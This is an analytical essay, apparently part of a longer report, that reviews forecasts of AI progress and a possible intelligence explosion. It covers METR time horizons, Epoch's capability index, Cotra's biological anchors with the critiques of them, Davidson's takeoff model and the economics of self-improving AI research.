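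Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by letting models use longer reasoning, but disputes that the cost will last. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch also gives little weight to the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the graphs had few points, and in another study a better RL method more than doubled the slope.

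Epoch's reply is strongest for work that AI can already do. An intelligence explosion depends on the first systems that can take over research, and these may be very expensive to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models. But if prices keep falling at the rate Epoch describes, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive would become affordable within two or three years, so its initial price would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

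Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference costs have risen partly because models have been taking on larger tasks. This part of the rise isn't a bad sign, since a month of human work also costs more than an hour. The useful comparison is between the model's cost and what a person would charge for the same task.

There is also a limit to how much progress could slow. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* considers what would happen if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. If methods still improved threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. That is about 60% of the pace of tenfold a year, so Ord could be right about an appreciable slowdown while AI continued to improve quickly. However, the calculation assumes that methods keep improving threefold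 a year, and that rate may itself depend on growing compute.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however much companies scale them. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reported that he considers them "not a viable path". He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world works, and that predicting the next token cannot replace planning. He has also argued that errors accumulate, so that if each token has a 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens will stay on course.

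That calculation assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, and results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks. They also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step and reject the proof if any step is wrong.

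LeCun's point about the physical world still holds despite these results, since mathematics and programming require very little knowledge of it. Ordinary office work is also still difficult for AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

It is also unclear what would prove LeCun wrong. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI. Researchers are trying to add better memory, continual learning and more robust decision-making, which Genewein and colleagues count as developments of the same approach. If a system with all these additions reached human level, LeCun could reply that it was no longer just a language model.

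LeCun's claim matters less for an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be good only at AI research. Language models could take over most of that work even if he is right about human-level intelligence.

### Why scaling alone doesn't give an explosion

If the trends in compute, spending and methods all continued, AI would keep progressing at about its present pace. An intelligence explosion needs much faster progress. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. To fit three years of this growth into six months, methods would have to become about 860 times as efficient, because compute would only double in that time. On the present trend, methods would become 1.7 times as efficient in six months.

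In a feedback loop that You and Bye describe, better AI already earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. This loop has helped produce the existing trends, so extending them already includes some of its effect. The loop is also slowed by the time it takes to build new chips and data centres, so an explosion in software would need a faster loop, in which AI improves the methods used to develop it.

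Scaling could bring AI to the point where a feedback loop of this kind takes off, and it may still matter afterwards if research turns out to need a lot of compute for experiments. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, a sign that more than scaling is already involved. But anyone who predicts an explosion from scaling trends still has to show that the feedback will be strong enough to cause one.

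## Capability trends extended into the future

Scaling laws predict a model's error, not its abilities, so some forecasters instead measure what successive models can do, fit a line to the results and extend it. They most often use METR's time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project acknowledged its flaws but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

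### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is measured in the time people take to do tasks. A model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, and a fourth person who gives up doesn't affect the figure.

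Models then attempt the same tasks several times each: about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and six times now. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way of writing it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

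A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

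METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
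| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The dates are release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which is dated March 2026, when METR evaluated it before its release. The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January. They predate a correction METR made in March. METR extended the series again in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is third-hand. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) repeats it, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, from The Information's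 account of the November update.

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In April, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.

The fastest figure also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, making the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

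METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on the January task set are unreliable. It fits a logistic curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The fit requires failures as well as successes, and the best models now fail very few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. Even Opus 4.5's central estimate of 320 minutes, well below 16 hours, had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

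A reanalysis suggests that METR's doubling time is more reliable than its horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

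### Extending the line to a working year

A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the 16 hours measured in March 2026, or just under seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). For the stricter standard, Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart, which is nine doublings short of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | A working year at 50% success | A working year at 80% success |
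|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2030 | June 2031 |

The doubling time matters most. It moves the 50% date by almost two and a half years, while the stricter success rate adds between six and fourteen months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point would move the middle row by only about five months. (The bottom row uses METR's rounded figure, and 196 days exactly would bring April 2030 forward to December 2029.)

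The result for GPT-6 Astra fits the middle row fairly well. At a doubling every four months, 16 hours in March would have grown to about 45 by September, close to the 40 hours in a working week. This is a weak check, because the 16-hour figure was a lower bound and METR changed the tasks in between. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it reaches a working year at 50% success in May 2028.

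All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. It has also seen no sign of growth slowing. But the dates in the bottom row fall around or after 2030, when limits on power, chips and money might already be slowing the growth in compute that helped produce the trend.

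### Is half the time good enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% bar because people can't rely on a system that fails half the time. On the curve with h at 16 hours and k at 1, a model would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Requiring 99% success would add 6.6 doublings to the 50% forecast. At four months per doubling, the date when the horizon reaches a working year would move from July 2028 to September 2030.

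METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. If so, accepting Marcus's objection makes the forecast date about two years later but doesn't change the direction of the forecast.

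A 50% success rate may be more useful for AI research than it sounds, because a company can rerun an agent whenever it can easily recognise a failure. Four independent attempts at 50% give a 94% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5's attempts were far from independent. It failed a third of the tasks every time, so even with unlimited retries and a perfect checker it would have completed only about two thirds. A time horizon combines occasional and consistent failures, and retrying only helps with the occasional ones.

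### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but the two trends are closely related. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that Epoch AI estimates the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The article also reported a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of the index that OpenAI maintains internally.

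Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's recent trend, but this only weakly confirms the estimate because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

Progress in the best public models sped up when reasoning models arrived, at least in some subjects. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Companies have targeted programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

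There is less evidence of a further acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He believes progress has accelerated, but his argument relies on the companies' unreleased models. The difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year can't establish whether it has, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

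### Naam's comparison with real research

In November 2026, Naam compared these trends with what AI agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons had predicted roughly six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long, and nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long.

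Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. He attributes the rest of the gap, which could be a factor of three or four, to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against forecasts that treat a horizon as a measure of ordinary work than against METR's account of what a horizon measures.

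A constant gap would delay the forecasts by only about 21 months, since a factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest why people can read the same data so differently. From March to October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon from the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

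On this reading, the agents got much better at long tasks that they still often fail, but not much more dependable on short ones. That would support Marcus, because METR's expectation that horizons at every success rate grow together would not hold for real research. It would also make the 80% column in the table above too optimistic. But two points are very few for a curve, and the 16-minute figure is far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the models improved faster than the success rates show.

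### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update was partly meant to test work that its earlier tasks left out, so Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

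Designing an evaluation is much closer to a researcher's job than fixing a well-described bug, so complete failure at it is evidence against an imminent Superhuman AI Researcher. But it is hard to estimate a date from that failure, because if no model has yet produced a useful design, there is no trend to extend. The first success could be a few months or many years away.

METR's earlier work found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though with horizons at different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If research judgement is improving as fast as coding but its horizon is 100 times shorter, it will reach any given horizon a little over two years after coding does, or a little over three years if its horizon is 1,000 times shorter. These guesses are too low if judgement improves more slowly, which is plausible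 because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

That month, forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates despite these results. Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He and others were reacting largely to METR's separate study of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. Their revisions don't address Naam's point about tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

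Mowshowitz thought the changes were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless development was deliberately slowed. He added that past observations are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can shift a predicted date a lot.

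### Why neither chart shows where an explosion starts

Epoch's method of calculating the ECI doesn't establish a score, such as 180 or 200, at which AI could run a research programme. Nor can we define a unit of capability and count how many are needed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so a ten-point gain may not be the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If so, whether a line on the chart is straight or bends upwards depends partly on the choice of scale.

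Hours are a more natural unit, but they don't solve the problem. The improvements needed to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be quite different from those needed to go from one-year to two-year tasks. A model that can plan, detect its mistakes and keep track of a project for a year may need very little further improvement to do so for ten years. In that case, measured horizons would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability.

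A company might get a large speed-up even from agents with fairly short horizons if its researchers could divide the work into small pieces and check the results with little effort. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however much progress they add up to.

Forecasters therefore have to choose the threshold themselves. Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder, and in April 2026 he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The one-month and hundred-year thresholds he has also considered are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years. If no finite horizon is enough, no date can be derived from the trend, however long it continues.

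## Estimates from the computing power that human-level AI might need

In compute-based models, forecasters set the threshold by estimating how many operations it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, rather than by using a benchmark. They then work out when a developer could afford that many. Moravec compared computers with the speed of a working brain, but a machine that fast would still have to learn, which may take far more computation than any one brain performs in a lifetime.

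Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted the best-known model of this kind in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that many of its numbers were still in flux. She was forecasting transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Her forecasting model estimates only the year in which a developer could afford to train a single AI model that would have this effect once many copies were at work.

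### The six anchors

Cotra started from the human brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible. It is unclear what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives the number of operations each anchor implies with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
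|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network matched to the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three neural-network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | |
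| Genome | The brain's speed, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the assumption that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra adjusted this estimate upwards but still gave it little weight, because human designs are usually worse than nature's, and because a very low computing requirement would have meant that a program like AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, had a substantial chance of already being transformative.

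At the other extreme, the evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search that produced the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm. The total over evolutionary history is ten trillion times the lifetime estimate.

For the neural-network anchors, she assumed a model that does about as much computation as a brain for each second's worth of experience, with as many parameters as networks of that speed usually have. Scaling laws then give the number of examples it must learn from. The difficulty is knowing how much experience makes one example. Cotra's term for this is the effective horizon length: the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. For learning to run a long project, it might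 be months. Her short range goes from one second to 17 minutes, her medium range up to 12 days and her long range up to 32 years, and each step up multiplies the compute by about 300. She considered this the largest uncertainty in the report. (This is not METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do.)

The genome anchor assumes far fewer parameters, but Cotra paired it with a long horizon because, in evolution, feedback on a set of genes comes only from how a whole life turns out.

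In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), the economist David Roodman mainly criticized the report for combining its anchors in a weighted mixture. He argued that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so a mixture of them may not describe any real possibility very well. In practice, the mixing seems to have mattered little. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

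### From a requirement to a year

Cotra needed three more forecasts to convert the number of operations required into dates. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this sum would double every two years, then grow more slowly, and never exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a million-fold, and that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

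Epoch AI reports that, with these inputs, the model gives an 8% chance that training a transformative model is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the early years, when unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays, and too low for the later years, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI.

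An illustrative calculation that ignores algorithmic progress shows how much the predicted date depends on growth in training compute. Suppose the largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, roughly Grok 4's total, and transformative AI requires 10³⁵. Compute must then grow 200-million-fold, which takes about 12 years at fivefold growth a year (5¹² ≈ 240 million), until about 2037. If growth instead slows to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the largest run in 2030 uses about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations, 64,000 times too few. Closing that gap takes another 27 years, until about 2057.

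| Requirement (FLOP) | Fivefold growth throughout | 1.5-fold growth after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10³⁵ | 2037 | 2057 |
| 10³⁷ | 2040 | 2069 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2045 | 2091 |

If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, even a large error in the estimated requirement has little effect on the predicted date. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one raises the requirement by a factor of 100,000 but delays the date by only about seven years. If growth slows, the same error shifts the date by almost three decades.

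Cheaper hardware and higher spending alone could not produce the left-hand column. At the 1.5-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar that Genewein and colleagues estimate, cheaper hardware would supply a factor of about 120 by 2037, and spending would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6 million. A run that cost $100 million in 2025 would then cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Anyone who expects such early dates is assuming that better methods will supply much of the increase, or that human-level AI will need less computing power.

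Cotra's own model has produced a similar spread. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about methods, but the model's median estimate still moved from 2050 to about 2090.

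These late dates rest on some inputs that soon proved wrong. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch AI's estimate of actual costs had passed that by 2023. Spending may not keep rising quickly for decades, though, and a slowdown around 2030 could still make their growth rates look reasonable. The superforecasters also put little trust in the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave a 3.75% chance, using a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

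### Cotra's revision towards 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030.

Her most important reason was that she was now forecasting a less capable model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most research and engineering in machine learning, because AI progress would then become many times faster and the resulting systems could automate the rest. If human researchers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would reduce this to one. Part of her revision therefore comes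 from forecasting an earlier event, which is also the more relevant one for an intelligence explosion.

The lower bar also reduced the compute requirement. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, which would take a lot of compute to train because each lesson might last hours or days. She saw little evidence in those two years that such training had come to need little compute. But an AI that writes and tests machine-learning code might not need that ability, since it could learn from large amounts of existing code and get quick feedback. She gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

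Another correction raised her 2020 estimate of computing power per dollar nearly tenfold. The original estimate used a chip that a newer one outperformed two to three times over, and rental prices two to three times what large companies paid. It also assumed that developers used a third of a chip's capacity, when they were approaching half. At the growth rates in her model, this correction brings the forecast forward by only two or three years, much less than the ten years by which she moved her median.

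She also cited the continued success of scaling, unexpectedly fast progress on some benchmarks, and the chance that AI would attract more investment and speed up research before it was fully transformative. She worried that she might be biased toward later dates, because a large revision would make her earlier views look worse, or toward earlier ones, because most people around her expected transformative AI soon and seldom told her that her dates were too early.

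Cotra's new figures put the chance at nearly 4% for each year from 2036 to 2040, and at only 1% for each year of the 2040s. Readers found the drop too steep. She replied that the chance per year should fall once growth in spending slowed, though she wasn't sure exactly how the numbers would work out.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors such as Cotra's at all, because the computation in brains or in evolution doesn't bound what an artificial design needs. In his view, a good design could need far fewer operations than a brain performs in a lifetime, and one that lacked some essential idea could use 10⁴¹ operations and still fail.

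His second argument was that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm changes, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. People could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900, and it would make little sense to describe that difference as a gain in efficiency.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander found both arguments persuasive but noted that they mostly make Cotra's forecast more uncertain, without showing whether it is too early or too late. Yudkowsky also argued for an earlier date because, if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce results, many people would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones, and some would probably find them.

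Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is still useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a cleverer approach would only bring the date forward. This is a good argument against the view that transformative AI is centuries away, but it doesn't justify 2050 as a central estimate. The limit also holds only if brute force would succeed, and Cotra put the chance of that at about 80%, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute.

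By early 2026, Cotra and Yudkowsky had each been partly right. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, with no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described. Reasoning models changed the trend in 2024, but Alexander doesn't think they amount to a new paradigm. Yet most forecasters now think 2050 is too late, so Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error. His reasoning also allowed for this outcome, since he expected AI to come early either because someone found a new paradigm or because deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra thought.

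A new paradigm is harder to distinguish from steady progress than this verdict implies. In Cotra's model, the large efficiency gain from the transformer would count as a smooth improvement in methods, though it came from a single invention.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's 2020 model, the pace at which chips and methods improve doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a 2023 model that covers takeoff as well as timelines. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he took the compute requirement for human-level AI from the biological anchors, then modelled how AI would affect research before it reached that level. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of them and AI that can automate all of them.

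In this feedback cycle, a training run with more effective compute produces AI that can do more of the tasks. The company runs many copies of this AI to do research. The copies use compute for experiments and develop better chips and methods. These increase effective compute, so the next model can do even more of the tasks.

A simplified example shows why the effect starts small. Suppose research needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI does its share at almost no cost, and people move to the tasks that remain. When AI can do 20% of the tasks, the same researchers can do 1.25 times as much work. At 50% they can do twice as much, and at 90% ten times as much. Most of the acceleration comes late in the gap, though the need for compute would limit it.

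Davidson's central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years. Including the feedback also moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Whether a three-year takeoff counts as an explosion depends on how much progress happens in those years. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, crossing it without any feedback would take about seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year, roughly the rate Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected. Crossing it in three years would require progress to average a little over twice the normal speed. That is a large acceleration but well short of years of progress in months, unless most of the acceleration came in the last part of the gap. A gap of a factor of 100 would take under four years to cross even without feedback, so a short takeoff in this model can come from a small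 gap as easily as from powerful self-improvement.

### The anchors and the compute of 2026

If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, a quarter of the lifetime anchor and far below all the others. But the anchors assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison must include six years of efficiency gains. Those runs were equivalent to roughly 10²⁸ operations using 2020 methods if efficiency rose 1.3-fold a year, about what Cotra expected, or nearly 2 × 10³⁰ if it rose threefold a year.

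On either figure, AI has reached the lifetime anchor, if only just on the lower one, without making the economy grow ten times faster. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight, and 10²⁸ was the middle of a wide range. The anchors she gave most of the weight haven't been tested yet. Even on the higher figure, the largest training runs used about 1/55 of the computing power in the short-horizon anchor and less than 1/10,000 of that in the medium-horizon one.

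The years since 2020 have been a much better test of the other half of the model, the forecast of what developers could afford. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared the predictions with Epoch AI data. Cotra and Davidson had come fairly close on spending and the price of compute. They had expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was around 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected. GPT-3 used about 10²³ operations in 2020, and reaching 10³⁵ from there takes 22 years at the slower rate but under 12 at the faster one.

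Most of the error came from Cotra's reliance on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because researchers had been aiming directly at that benchmark, and she expected slower progress towards something as vague as transformative AI. Without her adjustment, methods in the model would have improved about 1.7-fold a year, still much less than threefold. The adjustment therefore accounts for only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest. Image recognition was by then an easy problem with few large gains left, unlike frontier AI.

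Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had called it a weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), assumed faster progress in methods and got a median of 2036. He also thought the original model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices and methods improve. If Cotra had given those rates a wide range, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

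Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI when it uses Epoch AI's numbers, which makes the model look accurate apart from one bad input. The result isn't independent evidence for 2030, because the computing power that human-level AI would need is as uncertain as it was in 2020. The threefold gain in efficiency may also depend on growing compute. If AI falls short of human level in 2030 and growth in compute then slows, the corrected model will give much later dates, as the illustrative calculation does.

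Companies train language models largely by next-word prediction, where the effective horizon is about a second, and the best models can now finish some tasks that take people days. That suggests training on quick feedback goes further than Cotra assumed in 2020. If it goes far enough to automate AI research, the relevant requirement is closer to 10³² than to 10³⁵. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the largest runs would reach 10³² around the end of 2027. Alexander regards METR's results as ruling out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not human-level, but this confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the effective horizon of its training.

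The growth of reinforcement learning, however, suggests that more compute will be needed. In much of it, a model gets feedback only after a whole attempt, so longer tasks mean longer horizons and more compute for each piece of feedback. If research judgement can be learned only from projects that run for weeks, the medium- and long-horizon anchors are still relevant, and 10³² FLOP will be too little.

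## Theory of the self-improvement loop

Cotra's model forecasts when developers could afford to train AI that takes over research, but not whether progress would then accelerate. That depends on whether the growing AI workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Forecasters calculate this with an equation from the economics of innovation.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) introduces the problem with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same computers can now run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce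 keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the first three doublings take two months, one and a half months and just over one month. If that pattern continues, efficiency in theory becomes infinite after eight months. In this example, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth equation

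The general version is:

growth rate of software = k × (research input)^λ × (software level)^(−β)

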